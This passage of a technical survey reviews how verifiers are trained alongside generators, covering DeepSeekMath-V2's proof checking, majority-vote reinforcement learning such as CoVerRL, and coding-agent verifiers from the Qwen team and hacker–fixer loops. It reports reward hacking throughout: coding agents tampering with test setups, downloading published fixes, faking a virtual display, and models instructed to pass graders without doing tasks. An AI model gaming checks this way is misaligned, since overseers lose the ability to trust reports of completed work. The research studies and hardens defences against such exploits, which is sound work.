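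*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested leading models, though not DeepSeekMath-V2, on 888 machine-written proofs with expert labels. The best model overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.8% of them for sound reasons. So about a fifth of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons, which is the problem the second check is meant to fix.

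Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier in two ways. When they rewarded only the verdict, it rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs. When they rewarded the analysis too, it rejected 72.1% and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. This suggests that checking the reasons can improve the verdicts, but the test had only 94 proofs, and the difference was fewer than five of them. Their check also compares each analysis with an expert's notes, so it can penalise missed errors as well as invented ones.

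### Rewarding the generator for admitting mistakes

The generator writes a proof and then grades it, using the same scale and format as the verifier. Shao and colleagues added this self-assessment because the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. If the output has the right format, the reward is

```
reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof)
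       + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (second check of the self-analysis)
```

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. In the table, the generator reports no invented faults.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw in its proof, but a much larger one for fixing it. A generator that can find its own mistakes can therefore increase its reward by correcting them before it answers.

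Both parts of the reward depend on the verifier's judgement. If the verifier judges a flawed proof correct and the generator does too, the generator earns the full reward of 1. In Tango, such a solution would usually still lose reward because its final answer wouldn't match the answer key. DeepSeekMath-V2 has no answer key, so its resistance to hacking depends on how good the verifier is and how quickly it improves.

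### Labelling new proofs by checking them many times

Each training round begins with the verifier. The generator then starts from the verifier's weights and is trained to write proofs. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that can both check and write proofs. As the generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs labels for the new proofs.

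At first, experts labelled them with the help of several machine-written analyses per proof. Shao and colleagues noticed that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and used this to automate the work:

1. The verifier writes *n* separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs the second check *m* times and takes a majority vote on whether the fault is real.
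3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1. Otherwise the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

The paper gives no values for *n*, *m* and *k*. Suppose that *n* is 8 and *k* is 2, and that two analyses score a proof 0, one scores it 0.5 and five score it 1. If the second check confirms both zeros, the proof is labelled 0. If it confirms only one zero, the proof goes to an expert or is thrown out. If it rejects all three scores below 1, the proof is labelled 1.

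Repetition helps because one analysis can easily miss a subtle flaw. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others, then at least one of 64 will almost certainly find it. But repetition also produces more false alarms. If each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw in a sound proof, then 96% of sound proofs will receive at least one false report from 64 analyses, so the procedure needs the second check.

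In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no rate of agreement.

### Competition results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, the final model also used a large search. It wrote 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It then paired each of the best 64 proofs with eight analyses and wrote a revised proof from every pair, producing 512 new proofs. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

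Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs, so the results are not official competition marks. Shao and colleagues' own experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind. The IMO-ProofBench percentages in the table come from *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, an NVIDIA report (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | DeepSeekMath-V2 | For comparison |
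|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% of points | Gold-medal level |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems and part of another, 73.8% | Gold-medal level |
| Putnam 2024 (university students) | 118 of 120 points | Best human score: 90 |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic | 99.0% | Gemini Deep Think: 89.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced | 61.9% | Gemini Deep Think: 65.7% |

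These results are good evidence against severe reward hacking. The experts accepted complete solutions to 20 of the 24 competition problems, and Shao and colleagues report that those solutions had passed all 64 checks. If the generator had mainly learned to fool its verifier, the experts would have found serious errors in the proofs that the verifier rated highest. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

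The paper's other tests are less informative. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own verifier graded the proofs. The other two models had never trained against that verifier, so the comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2.

Much of the performance depends on the search. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeekMath-V2 without it, using Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. The model averaged 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench, compared with 80.2% overall in the expert-graded results. The different grader could explain part of the gap. Other systems have since overtaken DeepSeekMath-V2 on the advanced problems, including Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had 76.7% on the leaderboard by March 2026.

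### What still depends on people, and the missing control

DeepSeekMath-V2 needs people during training as well as for the final grading. They wrote the scoring rules, graded the first proofs, graded the analyses that trained the meta-verifier, and labelled new proofs in the earlier rounds. Only the last two rounds used no human labels. Qu and colleagues consider the system expensive and hard to reproduce, partly because it needs human judgement at several stages and DeepSeek has not released the training data.

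Shao and colleagues do not report a control experiment with a frozen verifier, which would mean keeping the first round's verifier, training the generator against it for as long as in the full system, and having experts grade the proofs from both generators. They also do not report how the verifier's accuracy or the generator's expert grades changed from round to round. Readers therefore cannot tell how much retraining the verifier contributed, compared with the first set of expert labels, more training of the generator or the search.

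Qu and colleagues show that a model can also learn to write proofs from a fixed verifier. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then trained it by GRPO. Throughout the GRPO training, GPT-OSS-20B graded the model's proofs from 0 to 7 using a detailed marking scheme for each problem. The reinforcement learning raised the model's score on another benchmark, ProofBench, from 33.3% to 44.9%, but raised its score on IMO-ProofBench only from 39.5% to 40.0%.

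An experienced evaluator read a sample of the small model's proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. However, the evaluator's judgments were compared with grades from Gemini 3 Pro, which Qu and colleagues used for testing, so the check could have missed tricks that worked only on GPT-OSS-20B, the grader used in training. The experiment also cannot replace the missing control, because its grader had marking schemes, which DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier lacks, and the small model had already learned from DeepSeekMath-V2.

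### When repeated checks share the same error

Automatic labelling is easiest to justify if different analyses of a proof make different mistakes. But the same model produces all the analyses, and it may miss some errors however many times it analyses the proof.

Suppose again that a single analysis finds the flaw in a flawed proof 20% of the time on average. In the second column of the table, that chance is the same for every flaw. In the third, the verifier misses a tenth of the flaws every time and finds the others about 22% of the time.

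| Number of analyses | Flawed proofs missed, no blind spots | Flawed proofs missed, with blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 17% | 22% |
| 64 | less than 0.0001% | 10% |

A test with single analyses could not tell these two verifiers apart. If half of the new proofs are flawed, the verifier with blind spots would give the top label to 5 flawed proofs for every 50 sound ones. About 9% of its top labels would be wrong, and the next verifier would learn to approve those flaws.

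Meanwhile, the generator earns full reward for the same flaws. If training made them common enough to appear in half of all flawed proofs, a third of the top labels would be wrong. Retraining on those labels would then make the verifier even more likely to miss these flaws.

Kong and colleagues' results show that repeated checks can depend strongly on each other. Their final verifier uses a rule from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) and accepts a proof only if all eight of its checks do. A single check wrongly accepted 23% of invalid proofs, and 15% passed all eight. If each check had a 23% chance of accepting any invalid proof, independently of the other checks, fewer than one in 100,000 would have passed. The share of valid proofs that passed fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%, whereas independent errors would have cut it to about 19%. The eight checks mostly gave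 the same verdict, but requiring agreement still caught about a third of the invalid proofs that a single check accepted.

Averaging many grades does not solve this problem either. Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale grade each of DeepSeekMath-V2's published proofs for the advanced IMO-ProofBench problems 64 times. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the grader as a high-compute version with gold-medal results. The grades it gave averaged 73.8%, almost 12 points above the human grade of 61.9%.

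When Yang and colleagues gave a proof zero if any of its 64 grades was zero, the result fell to 57.7%, much closer to the human figure. But they chose this rule after comparing the grades with the human score for the same proofs, so it may work less well on other proofs. The model and the human graders may also have disagreed about which proofs were wrong, even though their totals were similar.

A verifier from another developer may miss the same kinds of errors. Kong and colleagues classified the invalid proofs that two unrelated models, GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, had accepted. Faulty reasoning and structural problems, such as incomplete arguments, accounted for 88% of GPT-5.5's misses and 84% of Intern-S2's. These categories are broad, so the two models may still have accepted different proofs. Counting how many invalid proofs both accepted would show whether combining the models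 would help.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean offer more independence because they do not share a language model's blind spots. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's successor model scored 120 out of 120 on the Putnam 2025 problems by combining informal reasoning with formal verification to expose gaps in the arguments. If training used the same combination, a failed formal proof could point to a gap that every informal check had missed. The formal version would still have to state the same theorem as the original problem, and a model that wrote both the informal proof and the formal version could repeat the same misunderstanding in each.

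## CoVerRL: training both roles without an answer key

Label-free reinforcement learning starts with no labels, unlike DeepSeekMath-V2, which began labelling its own proofs only after experts had graded the first ones. The generator answers each question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. CoVerRL adds a verifier and trains it using the same most common answers.

### Rewarding the most common answer

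The standard label-free method is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. The generator writes 64 answers to a question. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trains the generator on 32 of the answers. Because the method needs no answer key, a model can practise on the test questions themselves. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on four benchmarks from 31.1% to 54.9%.

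The votes can also be wrong. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, but five of eight samples say 15.

| Answer | Samples | True reward | Reward from the vote | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.29 |

The update makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely. At the probabilities in the table, 12 wins a vote among eight samples about 11% of the time, with ties settled at random. Once 15 is at 75% and 12 is at 15%, that chance drops to about 2%. When all eight samples are 15, every advantage is zero, so training on this question can no longer correct the error.

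Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. They track label accuracy, the share of questions where the voted answer is right, and reward accuracy, the share of outputs that get the correct reward. In the table, only the 9 gets the correct reward. A wrong vote does less harm when the wrong answers differ. If two samples said 15, one said 12 and the other five each gave a different wrong answer, five of the eight rewards would be correct. Training makes the answers more alike, so wrong votes do more harm as training continues. When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL, reward accuracy fell from about 95% to 80%, while label accuracy stayed around 70%.

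Wrong answers that become dominant early tend to remain dominant. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions and found that sampling noise often decided which of two close answers became dominant. They kept training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer overtook it.

The damage depends heavily on the model. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual MATH-500 problems through TTRL training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of them and newly learned 0.2%, whereas the stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the model's average accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so it may depend on the paper's definition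 of "worse".

### How CoVerRL filters the votes

CoVerRL uses one model as both generator and verifier, so the roles share parameters, as in ANCORA. Each training step covers 64 questions:

1. The generator writes 32 solutions to each question, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The verifier assesses up to eight of the solutions that reach this answer. If half or more of its verdicts are "Incorrect", CoVerRL drops the question.
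3. For each question that remains, CoVerRL picks a solution with the least common answer, and the verifier writes the same number of assessments of it.
4. Wherever the verifier's verdict is "Incorrect", the generator reads the assessment and writes six revised solutions.
5. GRPO updates the model on the solutions, assessments and revisions together.

The filtering rule in step 2 is

```
keep the question if  (number of "Correct" verdicts) > (number of verdicts) / 2
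```

Every output earns a reward of 1 for correct format and another 1 for matching its label. For solutions and revisions, the label is the provisional answer. For assessments, the label is "Correct" if the solution gives the most common answer and "Incorrect" if it gives the least common one.

In the example, the verifier would assess the five solutions with the answer 15, and the question would stay if it accepted at least three. The verifier would also write five assessments of the solution with the answer 9. Using the least common answer avoids training the verifier to reject 12. This choice mattered little in practice, since picking a minority answer at random lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point on first attempts and 0.3 points after revision.

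Step 3 keeps the two labels balanced so that the verifier can't do well by always giving the same verdict. Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an earlier method, PAG, which does not balance the labels. The verifier came to reject almost every answer, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. PAG also uses PPO instead of GRPO, so the lack of balance may not be the only cause.

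### Gains over TTRL

Pan and colleagues trained three models on questions from the MATH training set, without the answers. At test time, each model solves a problem, checks its solution and revises it if the check fails. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Before training, first attempt (%) | TTRL, after revision (%) | CoVerRL, first attempt (%) | CoVerRL, after revision (%) |
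|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 29.4 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

After revision, CoVerRL leads TTRL by 4.7 to 5.9 points. TTRL never trains a model to check or revise its work, so comparing first attempts is a fairer test of the generator. CoVerRL leads by 2.7 to 3.8 points on first attempts.

CoVerRL also used a looser cap than TTRL on how much one update can raise a token's probability, 28% instead of 20%. With the 20% cap, CoVerRL's lead on Qwen3-1.7B-Base shrinks from 3.8 points to 1.3 on first attempts and from 5.7 to 1.7 after revision. TTRL's training collapsed when Pan and colleagues gave it the looser cap. CoVerRL's filter may make the looser cap safe, but most of the gain on this model depends on having both the filter and the looser cap.

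Lin and colleagues found that CoVerRL beat TTRL by 3.5 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, close to the 3.2-point lead on first attempts that Pan and colleagues originally reported. The lead was 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.4 points on Qwen3-4B, two models that Pan and colleagues had not tested. Stronger models may have less to gain because their votes are more often right.

Pan and colleagues removed one component at a time from the Qwen3-1.7B-Base run. These averages come from the individual benchmark scores.

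| Version | First attempt (%) | After revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoVerRL | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO grouping | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| No training on revisions | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| No filter | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Usual cap on updates | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| Frozen verifier | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| TTRL | 33.1 | 33.0 |

"Ordinary grouping" compares only assessments of the same solution, whereas CoVerRL also compares assessments of different solutions that reach the same answer. Freezing the verifier did the most harm, removing nearly all of the advantage over TTRL. But freezing it changes two things at once: the filter stays weak, and the shared model loses practice at checking solutions, which might have made it a better generator.

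### Does learning to check help a model solve problems?

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of practice at checking separately from practice at solving. They trained three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps, either only to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. The table shows how well each model then solved problems on six benchmarks and how well it judged another model's solutions.

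| Model size | Solving, trained to solve (%) | Solving, trained to judge (%) | Judging, before training (%) | Judging, trained to solve (%) | Judging, trained to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and the 7B model did so with about a quarter as many tokens. Training to solve did little to improve judgement in the two smaller models, but in the 7B model it improved judgement by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge, so the asymmetry may not hold for larger models.

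This makes it more likely that some of CoVerRL's gain comes from practice at checking. Without its filter, CoVerRL still beat TTRL by 1.5 points on first attempts, although that version also kept the revisions and the looser cap. CoVerRL mixes solving and judging into each update, which may not be the best way to combine the roles. Chen and colleagues found that alternating between separate phases of solving and judging gave better averages than mixing them at all three sizes. But their labels came from an answer key, and checking practice could help less when the labels come from votes.

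### How much the verifier improved

CoVerRL's best-known result is that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging its own MATH-500 solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. Part of the rise could come from a better generator. After training, 76.8% of the generator's first attempts were right, so a verifier that accepted all of them would have scored the same. The trained verifier scored about 10 points higher than that, a real gain but smaller than the full 32.5-point rise.

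CoVerRL works less well on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base was right on 9.8% of first attempts and judged 48.9% of its solutions correctly. If both figures cover the same solutions, it must have accepted roughly half of the wrong ones. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became slightly worse at judging solutions on GPQA-Diamond, where its accuracy fell from 56.9% to 55.2%. But its score on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a separate test of verifiers, rose from 58.6% to 70.0%, above the 67.3% of a 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

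Written reasoning seems necessary for these gains. When Pan and colleagues turned it off, the verifier's assessments shrank to only a verdict within 100 steps, and its accuracy stayed much lower than with reasoning.

With CoVerRL, reward accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed above 90%, and label accuracy rose from about 75% to nearly 88%. For Qwen2.5-7B, reward accuracy averaged 87.7% over the three kinds of output. Label accuracy seems to cover only the questions that the filter keeps, so it can rise without the generator improving. Suppose 70% of votes are right, and the filter drops half of the questions with wrong votes and 5% of those with right votes. Of every 1,000 questions, 665 with right votes and 150 with wrong votes remain, which raises label accuracy from 70% to about 82%.

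A simpler filter could also drop uncertain questions. Pan and colleagues tried keeping only questions where the top answer had at least 10% or 20% of the votes. This raised TTRL's label accuracy at first, but the advantage disappeared as the answers became more alike. CoVerRL's filter kept its advantage, so the verifier provides information that vote counts don't.

### When most votes share an error

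The verifier can never learn from a single question's labels that the question's most common answer is wrong. Suppose it writes eight assessments of solutions with the wrong answer 15 and accepts five. The question passes the filter, and the five mistaken acceptances again get an advantage of +0.77, while the three correct rejections get −1.29. If the verifier had accepted only four, CoVerRL would have dropped the question, and the correct rejections would have received no reward.

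Any ability to detect a shared error must therefore come from other questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how such transfer can work for a generator. At normal batch sizes, a question's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in its output, so the rest of the batch can outweigh a wrong label. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps and tested it on 66 hard held-out problems where its majority answer had been wrong. The majority answer became correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

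This works only if the errors on different questions do not push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between updates from correct and corrupted labels, which is 1 when the two updates point the same way. Flipping about 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine near 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way cut it to −0.13.

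The same reasoning should apply to a verifier, although Wilson and colleagues did not train one. Suppose a model usually gives both solutions to equations like x² = 9 but omits the negative one in most attempts at one question. On other questions, the majority answer includes both roots, so the verifier can learn to check for the negative root and may reject the majority answer to this one. If the model omits the negative root on almost every question, majority voting usually labels the mistake "Correct", and the verifier learns it too.

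Repeated practice on the same questions probably makes shared errors worse. TTRL went through AIME 2024's 30 questions 80 times, but CoVerRL went through its much larger training set only twice, which may be part of why CoVerRL's verifier could still improve. Even with fresh questions, Wilson and colleagues found that votes did not fully replace an answer key. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 was 77.2% with vote labels and 84.5% with the key.

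In an example from Pan and colleagues, the verifier repeats the generator's mistake. The problem asks for the angle between two lines, one of which satisfies 6x = −y = −4z. Setting these equal to *t* gives z = −t/4, but the generator writes z = t/4. The lines are perpendicular, but the wrong sign gives an angle of about 114.2°, which the generator miscalculates as 114.8° and then reports as 120°. The verifier copies the wrong sign and rejects the solution only because 120° doesn't match the calculation, so it would probably have accepted 114.2°.

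It is unclear how often the verifier catches errors that most votes share. As Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained, the share of wrong solutions the verifier rejected rose from 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of right ones. After 100 steps, it rejected about 40% of the wrong solutions to questions where the top answer had more than 20% of the votes, but seven of 32 votes are enough to pass that threshold. To settle this, Pan and colleagues would need to report the rejection rate separately for wrong answers with more than half of the votes.

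More samples would not help with these errors. With 64 samples instead of eight, the wrong answer, 15, would win the vote almost every time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between chance errors in a small sample and a bias in the model's most likely answer, which they point out generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from outside the model by using tools to check the answers and giving verified ones more weight in the vote.

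## Repairing verifiers for coding agents: the Qwen team's rewards and hacker–fixer loops

Running a program gives a verifier evidence that majority votes cannot, but a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands over many steps to complete a task, can interfere with the run. It may be able to change the tests, look up a published solution or replace a tool that the tests depend on.

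Two groups of researchers repair the verifier as agents find ways around it. The Qwen team at Alibaba adds new rules to a monitor between periods of reinforcement learning. The other group uses hacker–fixer loops, in which language models attack and repair a task's grading code before anyone trains or tests an agent on that task. Neither group trains the verifier's weights together with the generator's.

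### Why the Qwen team expects fixed rewards to fail

In June 2026, the Qwen team published *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which claims that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the generator improves. The paper bases this claim on the difference between what a user wants and what a verifier checks. Users leave much of what they want unstated, and often notice an omission only when they see a result that gets it wrong. Any test suite, rubric or scoring model is therefore a proxy for what the user wants, and a generator can learn to exploit it.

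A fixed reward can also stop working without any hacking, because GRPO learns little once nearly every answer passes. The Qwen team expects a cycle in which each improvement to the verifier helps until the generator outgrows it.

This argument shows that failure is likely, but not that it is inevitable. The team cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which shows that some policy could exploit almost any proxy, but not that training will find that policy. Arunkumar and colleagues' verifier with an outdated rule list, for example, did no measurable harm. The team also cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. But a training verifier does not have to settle every case, because it can reject whatever it cannot confirm, as Verus does.

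*The Verification Horizon* judges verifiers by three criteria and argues that most existing ones meet only two.

| Criterion | Question | Unit tests | Language-model judge | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Is it cheap enough to use throughout training? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faithfulness | How much of the user's intent does it capture? | A thin layer | Much of it | Much of it |
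| Robustness | Does it stay reliable on unusual inputs and under training pressure? | Relatively | No | Yes |

### Removing tasks with unreliable tests

The Qwen team builds training tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects on GitHub. An automated pipeline restores a project to its state before a fix, gives the agent a description of the problem, and uses the tests from the original fix as the verifier. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one.

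A task's tests can still fail to match its description. One task's entire description was "do-while loop", but its tests also required several operators. Another asked the agent to fix an import error but tested unrelated physics calculations. In a third, the expected output contained a typo, so a correct solution would fail.

To find such tasks, the team built a quality judge, an agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. It decides whether the description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the description asks for. When the judge was given example verdicts and the original fix, and the majority vote of three runs was taken, its F1 score against human labels was 90.8% for clarity and 81.2% for matching tests. Matching is harder to judge because the agent has to work out from the code which behaviour the tests cover.

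Tasks that the generator never solved were much more likely to have one of these faults, so some apparently hard tasks were actually broken. When the team trained a model only on tasks that passed the filter, the model did better on two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and about as well on a third. Since every task comes with its own verifier, removing a bad task improves both the data and the verification, which makes it hard to attribute the result to just one of them.

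### Monitoring how an agent reaches its solution

Tests that match the description can still reward an unwanted process. If an agent downloads the published fix, the final code is correct, so no test of that code can reveal the shortcut. A user who only wants the bug fixed might not mind, but a developer training an agent to debug software would count the pass as a false positive.

The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and blocked network access for tasks that did not need it. It then checked attempts at the training tasks by an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Of all attempts, 60.0% passed the tests. The agent retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed. When it tampered with the test setup, 41.5% of attempts passed.

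The team takes this as a sign that its protections had made tampering less useful. That may be right, but an agent may also tamper mostly when it is already failing, so the low pass rate does not show that tampering never helped.

The team added a monitor to reinforcement learning to discourage the shortcuts that remained. The monitor reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network requests, edited files and the final code. It compares this record with a list of patterns, each specifying the evidence to look for, the risk and the response. A match triggers a penalty, which lowers the reward for a solution that depends on a shortcut.

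After each training interval, a reviewing agent examines a new sample of attempts, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Any new kind of shortcut that keeps appearing is added to the list before the next interval.

### Reading the fall in hacked solutions

The team compared Qwen-Turbo after reinforcement learning with and without the monitor. It counted a solution that passed the tests as hacked if the attempt triggered the monitor, and as clean otherwise. The table shows averages over the three versions of SWE-bench. The last row adds the hacked and clean solutions.

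| Share of attempts | Without monitor (%) | With monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76 | 1.31 |
| Hacked solutions | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Clean solutions | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| All passing solutions | 68.79 | 61.09 |

About 42% of the passing solutions were hacked without the monitor, compared with less than 1% with it. The higher figure suggests that unit tests are less robust than their description as "relatively robust" implies.

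The 20-point rise in clean solutions does not mean that the agent became that much better at programming. The ordinary pass rate fell by 7.7 points. The unmonitored agent could perhaps have solved some of the hacked tasks honestly, but its clean score counts all of them as failures.

Among attempts that did not trigger the monitor, 65% passed without monitored training (40.22 out of 62.24) and 61% passed with it (60.53 out of 98.69). The two groups may contain different tasks, because the agent trained without the monitor may have used shortcuts mainly on hard ones. Still, the similar rates suggest that the monitor mostly changed how the agent worked. A fairer test of ability would block the shortcuts for both agents and compare their ordinary pass rates.

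The monitor that penalised shortcuts during training also decided which solutions counted as clean. Training gives the agent a reason to find shortcuts missing from the list, and the results would count those as clean, so the 0.56% is a minimum. People or an unrelated model would need to review a sample of the solutions it counted as clean to estimate how many shortcuts the monitor missed.

There is also no run in which the monitor kept its original list throughout, the equivalent of a frozen-verifier control. The comparison supports monitoring an agent's behaviour, but it cannot show how much updating the list contributed. The claim that verifiers must co-evolve with generators depends on that contribution.

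### What the Qwen team built and what it proposed

*The Verification Horizon* describes three other ways to judge work that unit tests cover poorly. For web pages, the team started with judges that scored screenshots, in some versions together with the source code. Generators trained against these judges wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. The team then built a judge that operates the page in a real browser and scores a recording of the session. Training with this judge raised test scores and kept code length stable.

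For everyday programming help, the team trained on the reactions of its own engineers. A language model labelled their replies in 125,528 conversations with a coding assistant as positive, negative or neutral. After the opening requests, 3.5% of replies were positive and 20.0% were negative. Training on these labels gave a score of 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The team did not train a scoring model on the replies, because it expected a stronger generator to exploit one. It used the recorded conversations directly, so no live verifier scored the generator's outputs during training.

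The last method judges whole software projects that an agent has written from a specification. An evaluator agent turns the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and scores the project. Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it, and some repaired the generator's bugs before grading. The team rewrote the instructions to prevent this. Between the first and fourth versions, the evaluator's accuracy at picking the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. Adding more detailed rules in a fifth version lowered it to 59.6%.

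The team used this evaluator only to select examples for fine-tuning. A model trained on 9,139 selected examples scored 23.5 on a project-writing benchmark, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number chosen at random. A model trained on all 19,050 available examples scored slightly higher, at 24.8, after more training.

The evaluator did not supply rewards during reinforcement learning, and it did not change as the generator improved. In their conclusion, the researchers propose a training loop that would periodically update the evaluator. Of the systems they built, the monitor with its growing list comes closest to a verifier that evolves with the generator.

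### How a hacker–fixer loop works

The Qwen team's monitor penalises an exploit after the generator has used it in training. A hacker–fixer loop instead searches for exploits in advance and repairs the verifier so it no longer rewards them.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) described the first version of the hacker–fixer loop. A hacker agent tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, and a fixer agent repairs the weakness the hacker used. A solver then attempts the task honestly to check that legitimate work still passes.

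An overlapping group published a more elaborate version in October. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first isolate the grading and then repeat a cycle of attack and repair:

1. **Isolate grading.** The system runs a reference solution and records which files it creates or changes. From these, it makes a list of the outputs that the verifier needs. Grading then takes place in a fresh copy of the environment that receives only the listed outputs, so an agent cannot tamper directly with the grading tools.
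2. **Search for an exploit.** The hacker reads the verifier's code and makes up to three attempts to earn the reward without completing the task. A judge checks whether a rewarded attempt was really a hack.
3. **Patch.** The fixer can change the grading code, the agent's working environment or the list of outputs.
4. **Validate.** A reviewer checks that the patch has not weakened or changed the task. The system replays known legitimate solutions, and a solver attempts the task afresh without hints. If any of these checks fails, the system rejects the patch and tells the fixer why.
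5. **Repeat.** The hacker attacks the repaired version. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds but can stop earlier if the hacker finds nothing more.

Unlike RLAC's critic, the hacker and fixer do not learn, and the improvements accumulate in the verifier's code. The hacker can read that code, which is meant to compensate for its weakness. If this lets it find exploits that a stronger agent would have to guess without seeing the code, the repairs may also hold against that agent.

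### How many tasks agents could exploit

To see how common the problem is, Zeng and colleagues audited tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. They told three leading models to pass each task's verifier without doing the task, but did not show them the verifier's code. They report that the models succeeded on 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. A language model decided which passing attempts were hacks, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand.

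The June paper counted fewer exploitable tasks, 323 out of 1,968 (16%). Both papers report the same 3,632 successful hacks by the same three models, so the difference appears to come from a recount rather than an increase in hacking between June and October. The number of exploitable tasks changed most for Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, where it rose from 13 of 89 to 47.

These figures come from agents that were told to cheat, and agents with ordinary instructions would probably hack fewer tasks. But an exploitable task is still a risk in training, because reinforcement learning can make even a rare exploit common.

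Many tasks had several weaknesses. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display, and the models found three separate ways to fake it, so blocking only one would have left the other two.

### Results on Terminal Bench

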